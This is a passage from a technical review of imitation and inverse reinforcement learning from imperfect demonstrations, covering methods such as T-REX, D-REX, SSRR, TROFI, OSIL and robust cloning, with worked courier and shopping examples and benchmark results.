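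| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Erratic | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED helped most when the demonstrators were both erratic and biased. ILEED, whose model doesn't include bias, did badly whenever bias was present. But the simulated biases came from separate, randomly initialised neural networks, so they didn't share a systematic direction. Demonstrations from people who learned from the same teacher or use the same faulty map would be a harder test.

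Another test combined records from a trained program with records from skilled human players of two Atari games. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. The human players had outscored the program in both games, but their records were hard to use because the colours and the timing of the screenshots didn't match the simulator. The gain therefore shows some tolerance for misrecorded data, but it is little evidence of how IRLEED handles human bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in a small grid world, so the offline results measure only performance.

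### What the analyst has to supply

| Method | Information needed | Mistakes it allows | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poiani and colleagues | An optimal demonstrator, and a limit on everyone else's loss | Any kind, within the limit | The "optimal" demonstrator isn't optimal |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit on everyone's loss, and a policy that is clearly worse | Any kind, within the limit | A limit that is too low excludes the true reward without warning |
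| ILEED | Who produced each record | Random actions, more often in some states than others | A common mistake looks like skill |
| IRLEED | Who produced each record, and how strongly to penalise bias | Personal biases and Boltzmann noise | A common bias becomes part of the reward |

The two kinds of method can give different answers from the same records. Suppose the fast road is better by 0.5, the careful courier takes it on 90% of trips, and a careless one always takes the scenic road. A model that estimates only the reward's direction and each courier's reliability can explain the records in two ways. If the fast road is better, the careful courier is fairly reliable, and the closest fit for the careless one is random choice. If the scenic road is better, the careless courier is perfectly reliable and the careful one chooses at random. The second explanation is wrong, but it makes the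 records about 1.4 times as probable as the first does for each pair of trips, and more than 600 times as probable after 20 pairs, because the careless courier is more consistent.

With correct bounds of 0.1 for the careful courier and 0.5 for the careless one, the feasible-set method allows the fast road to be anything from 0.11 worse to 0.5 better. If the manager swapped the bounds by mistake, the range would be from 0.56 worse to 0.1 better.

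## How do rankings, quality labels and outlier-resistant methods help?

A manager who can't quantify a courier's losses may still know which of two days went better, or be able to pick out a few clearly good or bad records. Failing that, the manager may know only that most of the log is sound. With any of this information, the analyst can assume less about the demonstrator but has to assume something about the manager who supplied it.

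### Rewards that explain a ranking

Suppose a log shows that the courier took three wrong turns on the first day, two on the second and one on the third, and the manager ranks the days in that order, from worst to best. A method that matches the courier's average feature values produces a policy that averages two wrong turns a day. But a reward based on wrong turns fits the ranking only if it penalises them, so the best day under that reward has no wrong turns, even though the log contains no such day.

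Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, their model gives the probability that τ₂ ranks above τ₁ as

exp(R(τ₂)) / [ exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) ].

The reward is a neural network that scores each state. Training minimises the sum of −log of this probability over all ranked pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the fitted reward. The formula is again the Boltzmann rule, but here it describes the person who ranks the trajectories, not the demonstrator. Like a demonstrator's random slips, ranking errors that don't depend on the stakes change the strength of the fitted preference but not its direction.

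### When the learner can beat the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for the learned policy to outperform the demonstrations:

best attainable value − demonstrator's value > ε_Φ + 2ε_R / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned policy's discounted feature totals and those of the optimal policy. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the learned policy's loss, so the condition requires this bound to be smaller than the demonstrator's loss.

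The absent-minded office worker from an earlier example lost 1.26 on average, with γ = 0.9. If the learned reward is accurate to within 0.05 everywhere, the second term is 1, which leaves 0.26 for ε_Φ. With an error of 0.07, the term is 1.4, which exceeds the worker's loss, so the guarantee no longer holds. Worse demonstrators are easier to outperform, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

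Rankings make an accurate reward more likely because any strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison also rules out some of the possible weights. Random cuts would each halve the remaining set on average, so seven would remove about 99% of it. Real comparisons often cut in similar directions, so they can remove less. They also can't reveal potential shaping when the two trajectories have the same length, start and end, because shaping then adds the same amount to both returns.

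### Making rankings from noise

The same paper introduces D-REX, which needs no human rankings:

1. Use behavioural cloning to copy the demonstrator.
2. Run the copy with increasing amounts of noise, so that it picks a random action with probability ε.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a policy on it.

Suppose a courier takes the fast road on 73% of trips. The copy takes it on 61.5% of trips with ε = 0.5 and on 50% with ε = 1. Fast trips are therefore more common in the higher-ranked runs, so the fitted reward favours the fast road and the final policy always takes it. If the courier instead has a bad habit of taking the scenic road on 70% of trips, D-REX learns to take the scenic road every time. For a single choice like this, D-REX works only if the best action is also the most frequent one, which is the same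 condition that Skalse and Abate found for the Boltzmann model.

Both methods did well on Atari games at a time when imitation learning rarely beat its demonstrators. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and the T-REX rankings used the true scores:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
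| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These are the best averages from three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The very high Q\*bert scores are also poor evidence that the reward was right. The T-REX policy learned a repeatable trick for scoring points, even though its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game. On Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

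Brown and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. They took the most common of six answers for each pair and discarded ties, but only 63% to 88% of the resulting rankings were correct, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a simulated robot task with artificial errors, it tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order.

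### How much worse noise makes a run

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this matters. Take three runs with total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, in order of increasing noise. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)),

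which is smallest when r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. The middle run therefore gets the same reward whether its noise level was 1% or 50%.

In tests on ten games and robot tasks, performance fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the shape of the curve depended on the task. Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and policy by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It then adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the rough reward's scores, and trains a new reward to reproduce the curve. It also generates its noisy runs differently from D-REX, using a policy and reward that it trained with noise. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards:

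| Robot | D-REX | D-REX with SSRR's noisy runs | SSRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Most of the improvement for the hopper came from the new runs, but for the ant the new runs helped only in combination with the curve. On a real robot arm, SSRR learned a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the human demonstrations did. That figure counts only successful strokes, and the robot failed on a quarter of its attempts.

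The height and slope of the curve still come from the rough reward, which assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator. If that reward gives a bad habit a high score, the curve will too. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) add that the damage from random noise depends on whether it hits a critical moment, and that noisy runs cover only some of the ways to do badly. They obtained similar or better correlations by making the policy worse systematically.

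### Ranking a fixed dataset

D-REX and SSRR have to run noisy policies in the environment, and T-REX has to train a policy there after learning the reward. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. It fits a T-REX reward to rankings of some of the trajectories in a fixed dataset, uses that reward to score every recorded state, and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that seeks high value while staying close to the recorded actions.

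The table gives average scores on a standard benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The methods ORIL and DWBC also receive some expert trajectories.

| Method | Walking and running robots (12 datasets) | Robot hand (12 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TROFI | 85 | 10 |
| Same algorithm with the true reward | 83 | 10 |
| ORIL | 67 | 2 |
| DWBC | 57 | 14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 49 | 59 |
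| Same algorithm with a constant reward | 36 | 2 |

The score of 85 comes from choosing the best share of trajectories to rank for each dataset, which an analyst couldn't do without the true reward. But ranking a fixed 5% of trajectories still gives an average of 80, and for one hopper dataset this meant ranking only ten. The rankings aren't the main cause of the poor results with the robot hand, since the true reward did no better.

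These scores are weak evidence of whether the learned reward is correct. On one hopper dataset, TROFI scored 80 and the true reward scored 59, apparently because the learned reward's long-run values were easier to estimate. On expert hopper data, even a constant reward scored 95, because staying close to an expert's actions is enough to score well.

Sestini and colleagues ranked trajectories by their true reward instead of using human rankings. When they moved 20% of the trajectories to random positions in the ranking, the score on one dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. Human errors may be less random. Suppose a manager ranks days by the number of parcels delivered, and the busiest days also had the most traffic. The learned reward may then be higher for heavier traffic, and more rankings from this manager will reinforce the error. Extrapolation makes the error worse, because the policy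 is then trained to reach heavier traffic than any in the log.

### Labels for good records

A *confidence label* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a record is to come from a good demonstrator. Pan and colleagues describe several methods that use such labels, or estimates of them, to give better records more influence. In the simplest version, the learner copies the recorded actions, weighting each record in proportion to its label.

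Suppose a log contains 40 fast trips and 60 scenic ones, and the fast road is better. Ordinary cloning takes the fast road 40% of the time. The result of weighted cloning depends on the labeller:

| Labeller | Label for fast trips | Label for scenic trips | Learned share of fast trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Hesitant but right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 | 13% |

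The labeller therefore has to judge how much more trustworthy one record is than another, whereas to rank them, the labeller only has to judge which is better.

A single label can show which kind of behaviour in a log is good. Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, treats every demonstrator's records as a mixture of one good and one bad kind of behaviour, but the log alone doesn't show which is which. If the log fits two couriers who behave well 80% and 30% of the time, it fits equally well if we swap the two kinds, so that the couriers behave well 20% and 70% of the time. An expert therefore has to judge at least one record. In simulations where every demonstrator's expertise was between 5% and 15%, LEOS-IL performed about as well as methods that used only the optimal records, though it also trained in the environment.

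Another approach combines a small set of trusted records with a large set of mixed quality. DWBC trains a classifier to tell trusted records from the rest and uses its output to weight the records in behavioural cloning. It treats the mixed records as unlabelled instead of bad, since many may be as good as the trusted ones. ORIL uses a similar classifier to learn a reward, and DemoDICE, from 2022, also supplements expert demonstrations with imperfect ones.

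If all 20 trusted trips take the fast road but only 40% of the mixed trips do, the classifier can learn that fast trips are good. But if the trusted trips all took place in the morning, time of day also separates the two sets, and good afternoon trips may lose most of their weight. The trusted set must therefore contain trips that are good but otherwise typical. The classifier also needs trajectories that differ in quality. ORIL scored only 32 and 19 on two expert datasets, which Sestini and colleagues attribute to its inability to tell good trajectories from bad when all were of similar quality.

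### Labels for behaviour to avoid

Sometimes it is easier to collect bad examples, such as drivers running red lights. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, combine a small set of such trajectories with a large mixed set that achieves the task but varies in safety. They train a cost model with the same formula as T-REX, so that trajectories from the set to avoid have a higher total cost than mixed ones. Some mixed trajectories are just as unsafe, but the comparisons still point the right way on average. The learner then minimises

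−log π(a|s) + α · Q_cost(s, π(s)).

The first term trains the learner to imitate the mixed data, and the second penalises the expected long-run cost of the learner's actions. The weight α increases when those actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones.

In six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards, OSIL learned safer policies than the other imitation methods while keeping most of the reward. SafeDICE, an earlier method that assumes every trajectory in the mixed data is either safe or very unsafe, did little better than plain behavior cloning on most tasks. In one task, results gradually worsened as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of trajectories to avoid from 50 to 5.

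OSIL learns what good performance looks like from the mixed set, so it needs many trajectories that already do the task well. It also needs the labelled bad examples to cover every important kind of danger. If they only show drivers running red lights, they can't teach the learner to avoid tailgating. And if they all happened at night, the cost model may penalise night driving.

### When some records can be anything

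An analyst with no labels may still believe that most of the log is sound. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines *contamination* as an adversary picking any fraction ε, below one half, of the N state-action pairs generated by an expert and replacing them with arbitrary pairs.

Boltzmann noise affects every choice but makes serious mistakes very rare. Contamination affects only a minority of records, but those can all be serious mistakes in the same direction.

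A small example shows what this does to a likelihood fit. Suppose nine records give a courier's speed through a junction, in kilometres per hour, and a faulty sensor recorded the last one:

| Group | Speeds | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28, 30, 32 | 30 |
| 2 | 29, 31, 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30, 29, 300 | 120 |

If we fit a bell curve of fixed width by maximum likelihood, its centre is the average of all nine speeds, about 60. The *median of means* is the middle of the three group averages, which is 30. It would still be 30 if the bad record were 3,000. But a second bad record in another group could make it badly wrong, because two of the three groups would then contain a bad record.

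Liu and colleagues apply this idea to behavioural cloning. They split the records at random into batches of size b, and write ℓ_j(π) for the average of −log π(a|s) in batch j. Their estimate is the policy π that minimises

max over π′ of median over j of [ ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′) ].

The method looks for a policy π that no rival π′ clearly beats on the middle batch. In practice, the algorithm reshuffles the batches at every step, finds the one with the median difference, and uses it to improve both π and π′.

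If a fraction ε of the records is bad, each batch can hold at most 1/(3ε) records, so that bad records spoil no more than a third of the batches. With 10% contamination, a batch can hold at most three records. Since a batch needs at least one record, this rule can't handle contamination above a third, although the definition allows up to a half.

With high probability, the loss relative to the expert is at most of order

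1/(1 − γ)² · √( log|Π| / N + τ ),

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent and τ is the final value of the objective. Liu and colleagues say that one part of τ is proportional to 1/b and the other comes from imperfect optimisation. More data shrinks only the first term under the root. If we ignore constants and set γ = 0.9, even batches of 100 records give a limit of 10, which is the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

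The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. Liu and colleagues took 60,000 records from expert policies for four simulated robots and replaced up to 20% of the actions with extreme or random ones. Their method performed almost as well as the expert throughout, while ordinary cloning failed badly. With 15% of the actions corrupted, ordinary cloning didn't improve even with 80,000 records. But the corrupted records were chosen at random, and random errors are much easier to handle than a consistent fault.

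### What outlier resistance removes

Methods that resist outliers can also discard genuine behaviour. Suppose a clean log shows a courier taking the fast road on 73% of trips and the scenic road on the rest. Liu and colleagues' objective groups the records into batches and uses the median batch. If the analyst allows for 20% contamination, each batch can hold only one record. The median record is a fast trip, so the objective selects a policy that always takes the fast road. With batches of three, the median batch contains two fast trips and one scenic trip, so the estimated share of fast trips is 67%.

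Always taking the fast road is an improvement if the scenic trips were slips. But a Boltzmann learner uses those trips to infer how strongly the courier prefers the fast road. The true log-odds of taking it are 0.99, but always taking it makes them infinite, and the second policy makes them 0.69. An earlier method, which Liu and colleagues call Noisy BC, repeatedly weights each record by the current policy's probability for it. Starting from the ordinary clone, this raises the share of fast trips from 73% to 88% and then 95%, which brings the log-odds to two and then three times their original value.

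Outlier-resistant methods also treat the majority's behaviour as correct. If careless couriers produced 60% of the log, these methods try to recover the careless behaviour and treat the careful couriers' trips as contamination. Errors can also be the majority in just one part of the log. If a faulty camera misrecords 15 of the 20 trips through one junction in a log of 1,000 trips, only 1.5% of the log is wrong, but most of the data for that junction is.

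### When the observer misreads the scene

If we know how recording errors arise, we can model them instead of discarding records. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee consider a robot that watches a person sort onions and put the blemished ones in a bin. The camera sometimes misses a blemish, so the person seems to throw away good onions.

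An *observation model* gives the probability of each reading for each true state and action. With a known model, an earlier method by Shahryari and Doshi applies Bayes' rule:

P(true trajectory | reading) ∝ P(reading | true trajectory) · P(true trajectory | reward)

It then fits a maximum-entropy reward to the feature totals of the probable true trajectories instead of the recorded ones. Suppose the camera misses 30% of blemishes but never reports one that isn't there, and the current reward implies that 5% of the onions in the bin are good. If the camera records an onion in the bin as good, the probability that it is blemished is 0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05), or 85%.

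If the observation model is unknown, the readings alone can't show whether an apparent mistake came from the demonstrator or the sensor. When 30% of the onions in the bin for blemished onions look good, the camera may be missing 30% of blemishes, or the sorter may be putting good onions there by mistake. To distinguish these cases, Arora and colleagues use the confidence scores that image-recognition software attaches to its readings. Their method, RIMEO, describes each scene by several yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished, and assumes that the camera misreads each one independently. It looks for the maximum-entropy error rates that agree with the scores, then uses them to learn the reward.

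On recordings of a human sorter, the policy learned by RIMEO chose the same action as the person in 96% of states. A simpler version that estimated the error rates by treating the readings as correct reached about 70%. In a simulated test with 12 blemished and 12 good onions, each method binned eight blemished onions, but RIMEO also binned one good onion and the simpler version binned three. The onion counts are small, and both tests measure behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned reward.

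The most important assumption is now that the confidence scores are accurate. If the software labels one type of blemish as healthy skin with high confidence, RIMEO will treat the reading as reliable and infer that the sorter wants to throw away good onions. More video from the same camera will produce the same error.

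## How can one tell whether a dataset fits the assumption?

A dataset can contradict an assumption only if the assumption rules out something the demonstrator might have done. Assuming optimality with an unrestricted reward rules out nothing, because any behavior is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Economists avoid this problem with a test that compares one person's choices under different prices.

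### Afriat's test

Suppose a record covers several weeks of shopping. In week k the prices are p_k, and the shopper spends the whole budget on the quantities x_k. A utility function *rationalises* the record if the shopper never passed up an affordable basket with higher utility. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents a theorem that Afriat published in 1967. It covers utility functions that increase with every quantity. One of them rationalises the record if and only if there are numbers u_k and λ_k > 0 such that

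u_s − u_k ≤ λ_k · ( p_k·x_s − p_k·x_k ) for every pair of weeks k and s.

Here u_k is the utility of the basket bought in week k, and λ_k is the utility that an extra unit of money would have added. A linear programme can check whether such numbers exist. The theorem excludes the all-zero reward, which would make any choice optimal, by assuming that the shopper always wants more.

Suppose the office worker spends 9 a week on doughnuts and coffee:

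| Week | Doughnut price | Coffee price | Doughnuts bought | Coffees bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had 3 left over. The inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible, so no such utility function explains her choices. If she had instead bought 2 doughnuts and 5 coffees in the second week, that basket would have cost 12 at the first week's prices. Then u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 would satisfy both of the resulting inequalities.

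Passing the test with so little data is weak evidence that the shopper fits the assumption. Someone who picked a random point on each week's budget line would fail only one time in nine, and nobody could fail if relative prices never changed. Failing isn't conclusive either, since the shopper's tastes may have changed or she may have been buying for a colleague.

One careless purchase can make a long record fail, so economists also measure how badly it fails. Krishnamurthy describes several indices. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the observations that is consistent, which is ½ here. The Afriat index is ⅔, so the contradiction disappears if we allow the shopper to waste up to a third of her money.

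### When the record is noisy

Suppose the recorded quantities contain errors, so that the analyst sees x̄_k = x_k + ε_k. Krishnamurthy loosens every inequality by the same amount of money T:

u_s − u_k ≤ λ_k · ( p_k·x̄_s − p_k·x̄_k + T )

The test statistic T\* is the smallest non-negative T for which a solution exists. If the shopper does maximise utility, T\* can't exceed

M = max over k ≠ s of p_k·(ε_k − ε_s),

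the largest distortion that the errors cause in any comparison. The analyst simulates M from the known distribution of the errors and rejects utility maximisation if M would reach T\* at most 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly rejecting a true maximiser is then at most 5%.

In the doughnut example, T\* is 3. If each quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4, M reaches 3 about 2% of the time, so the analyst rejects the assumption. If the standard deviation is 1, that figure rises to about 34%, and recording errors could easily explain the contradiction.

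This noise affects the record rather than the shopper's decisions, so a careless purchase still counts as evidence that she isn't maximising. The 5% limit doesn't apply to how often the test misses a shopper who doesn't maximise anything. Krishnamurthy reduces such misses by choosing new prices to expose contradictions, but that isn't possible with a fixed log.

### Why the Boltzmann model is so hard to contradict

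A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so no single choice can rule out the model. Choice frequencies in one environment can't rule it out either because, as Skalse and Abate note, every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. We can find such a reward by setting each optimal Q-value to (1/β) log π(a|s) and solving for the reward.

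A test needs more observed frequencies than unknowns. Assuming an anchor action with a known reward in every state doesn't meet this requirement because, as Rawat and Rust explain, it leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as free choice probabilities. The analyst therefore gets a unique answer and a perfect fit even if the anchor is wrong.

Restricting the reward is one way to make the assumption testable. A reward that depends only on the place can't explain a courier who heads for the station 80% of the time from the station but only 50% of the time from the harbour. If the log has 100 visits to each place, it is about 25,000 times as probable under a table of these two frequencies as under the best place-only reward. Either the restriction or the choice rule is wrong, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

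Data from **a second environment** can also test the assumption. The earlier courier heads for the station 80% of the time from either place, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. During the flood, a courier who sets off from the station ends up back at the station. Suppose the courier now sets off from there half the time. Only the place reward fits this, and under that reward the courier should still leave the harbour for the station 80% of the time, because the flood doesn't affect trips in that direction. If the log shows 60%, no unchanged reward fits both periods. The two environments give four frequencies, but only three numbers in the reward affect behaviour, so one frequency can be used as a check.

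**Known changes in incentives** test the exponential rule more directly. Suppose the courier takes the fast road on 73% of trips, and a bonus of 1 per fast trip raises this to 88%. The log-odds have risen by 1, so β is 1 per unit of bonus, and a bonus of 2 should raise the share to 95%. If the share stays at 88%, either the rule fails or the second unit of money is worth less to the courier than the first. A share of 95% would not show that the scenic trips were mistakes, because a courier who always chose the better road, given Gumbel shocks to reward that the observer can't see, would produce the same share.

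**Repeated visits** can contradict the model even in one environment, because the model assumes that choices are independent, as Bajgar and colleagues state explicitly. If 27 of 100 logged trips take the scenic road and the choices are independent, the scenic trips should form about 20 separate runs. If they form only two, no reward for the two roads can explain the pattern. But the cause may be something missing from the record, such as two weeks of roadworks.

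### Checks for an ordinary log

The easiest check is *held-out likelihood*, the probability that a fitted model gives to records set aside before fitting. It can reveal overfitting and help compare restricted models, but a model with the wrong reward can still score well. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because the better one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one. Held-out records of the same journey will fit this mistaken conclusion just as well.

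Prediction scores can mislead even when the aim is only to copy behaviour. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained robot policies on the same information but scaled the inputs in four different ways. The prediction losses were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially, apparently because the policies behaved differently in unfamiliar states.

Predicting behavior in a changed environment is a more demanding test. Many logs contain natural experiments, such as a road closure on a courier's route, and the analyst can fit the reward to the earlier records and predict the later ones. This tests very little if the change barely affects the courier's options. A failed prediction might only mean that the courier hadn't yet heard about the closure. Even a successful prediction doesn't rule out a planner and reward that are both the reverse of the true ones,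 because that pair predicts the same behavior.

The analyst can also plot error rates against the estimated loss from each error. Under the Boltzmann rule with two options, the log-odds of choosing correctly rise linearly with the loss. If a driver is distracted 1% of the time and then picks at random, the error rate instead levels off at about 0.5%. The loss estimates should come from outside the model, for instance from minutes lost, because a flexible reward fitted under the Boltzmann rule will put the points on the line whether or not the demonstrator follows that rule. The plot also needs many high-stakes choices, and it can't reveal mistakes the analyst has classified as correct.

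Errors may also cluster by person. Suppose ten couriers make ten trips each and take the scenic road on 27 of the 100 trips. If they all shared one reward and one β, most of them would take it between one and four times. If three couriers took it nine times each and the others never did, the pooled model is clearly wrong, though one can't tell from the log whether those three have different tastes or a faulty map. If all ten held the same false belief throughout the log, their errors would not cluster by person.

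Agreement between rewards estimated separately for each demonstrator is only modest evidence that the dataset fits the assumption, because it rules out large individual quirks but not a bias they all share. Disagreement may reflect real differences in what the demonstrators want, unless something outside the dataset, such as a shared pay scheme, suggests that their rewards should match.

Finally, the analyst can refit the reward with other values of β and γ. This shows how much a conclusion depends on them, but not which values are right, because a flexible reward can fit equally well with all of them. For the courier with a place-only reward, an hour at the station is worth 1.54 more than an hour at the harbour if γ = 0.9, and 2.77 more if γ = 0.5. Halving β doubles either estimate. A conclusion that holds in every refit may still be wrong if the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, because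 no value of γ can represent that.

### How human demonstrations differ from synthetic ones

Many experiments in earlier sections used trained programs as demonstrators, often with added noise. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether such data can replace human data. They studied methods that train a policy until a second network, the discriminator, can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. They trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings on ten tasks, using 11 demonstrations per task. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had both human and synthetic demonstrations.

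The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were synthetic or human. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic data but hurt with human data. The best formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward also differed, and human data required more protection against overfitting. Orsini and colleagues point out that people may pause to think, so the most frequent action in a state can be to do nothing. This would violate the earlier condition on the most frequent action.

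However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and part of the difference may come from how the data was collected. People could stop when they judged the task complete, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Some of the human hammering demonstrations also probably failed.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues found a similar reversal with fixed datasets in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Their machine data came from a program at various stages of training. One human dataset came from a single experienced operator and another from six operators of varying skill. The table shows success rates for placing a can in a bin. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method that also uses a reward for completing the task.

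| Source of data | Behavioural cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program at various stages of training | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| One experienced operator | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Six operators | 86% | 100% | 63% |

BCQ was the best of these three methods on machine data and the worst on human data. This comparison doesn't separate the source of the data from its quality, because the machine data included many failures. But memory also helped much more with some human data, raising the success rate from 17% to 71% with the experienced operator's data on a task in which two robot arms hand over a hammer. This suggests that people's actions depend on their earlier actions as well as the current state, contrary to all three standard behavioural models.

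*SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a more recent comparison, controlled for several of these differences. It kept only successful synthetic episodes and used the same number of episodes, source of starting positions, policy and training budget for the synthetic and human data. Robots trained on the synthetic demonstrations succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for those trained on human demonstrations. The two sets of demonstrations differed in their motion statistics, but they were about equally varied on one group of tasks, so a lack of variety doesn't seem to explain the gap there.

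Park and Levine tried to reproduce the relevant features of human data with a scripted demonstrator that picks a plan, follows a smooth path, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Policies that chose each action from the current state alone failed almost completely, even with unlimited new data, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. When the demonstrator made a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but didn't close, so dependence on an earlier plan explains part of the difficulty. Giving the policy a history of past states improved the prediction loss but didn't reliably improve performance, whereas it did in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments.

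Grouping similar states and similar actions in a log can roughly show how varied the behaviour is. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses ten groups of each and measures how often states in one group lead to that group's most common kind of action. The measure runs from 0.1 for random behaviour to 1 for complete consistency. A low value can mean either mistakes or several equally good ways of doing the task.

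Benchmarks that add independent noise to a trained policy therefore test only the kind of imperfection that the standard models handle best. A more realistic benchmark would include demonstrators who have different habits and whose mistaken beliefs last for many steps. But all the comparisons in this part measure only how well a robot performs. To measure whether a method recovers what people wanted, researchers need human demonstrations of tasks whose goals they already know, as in Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment.
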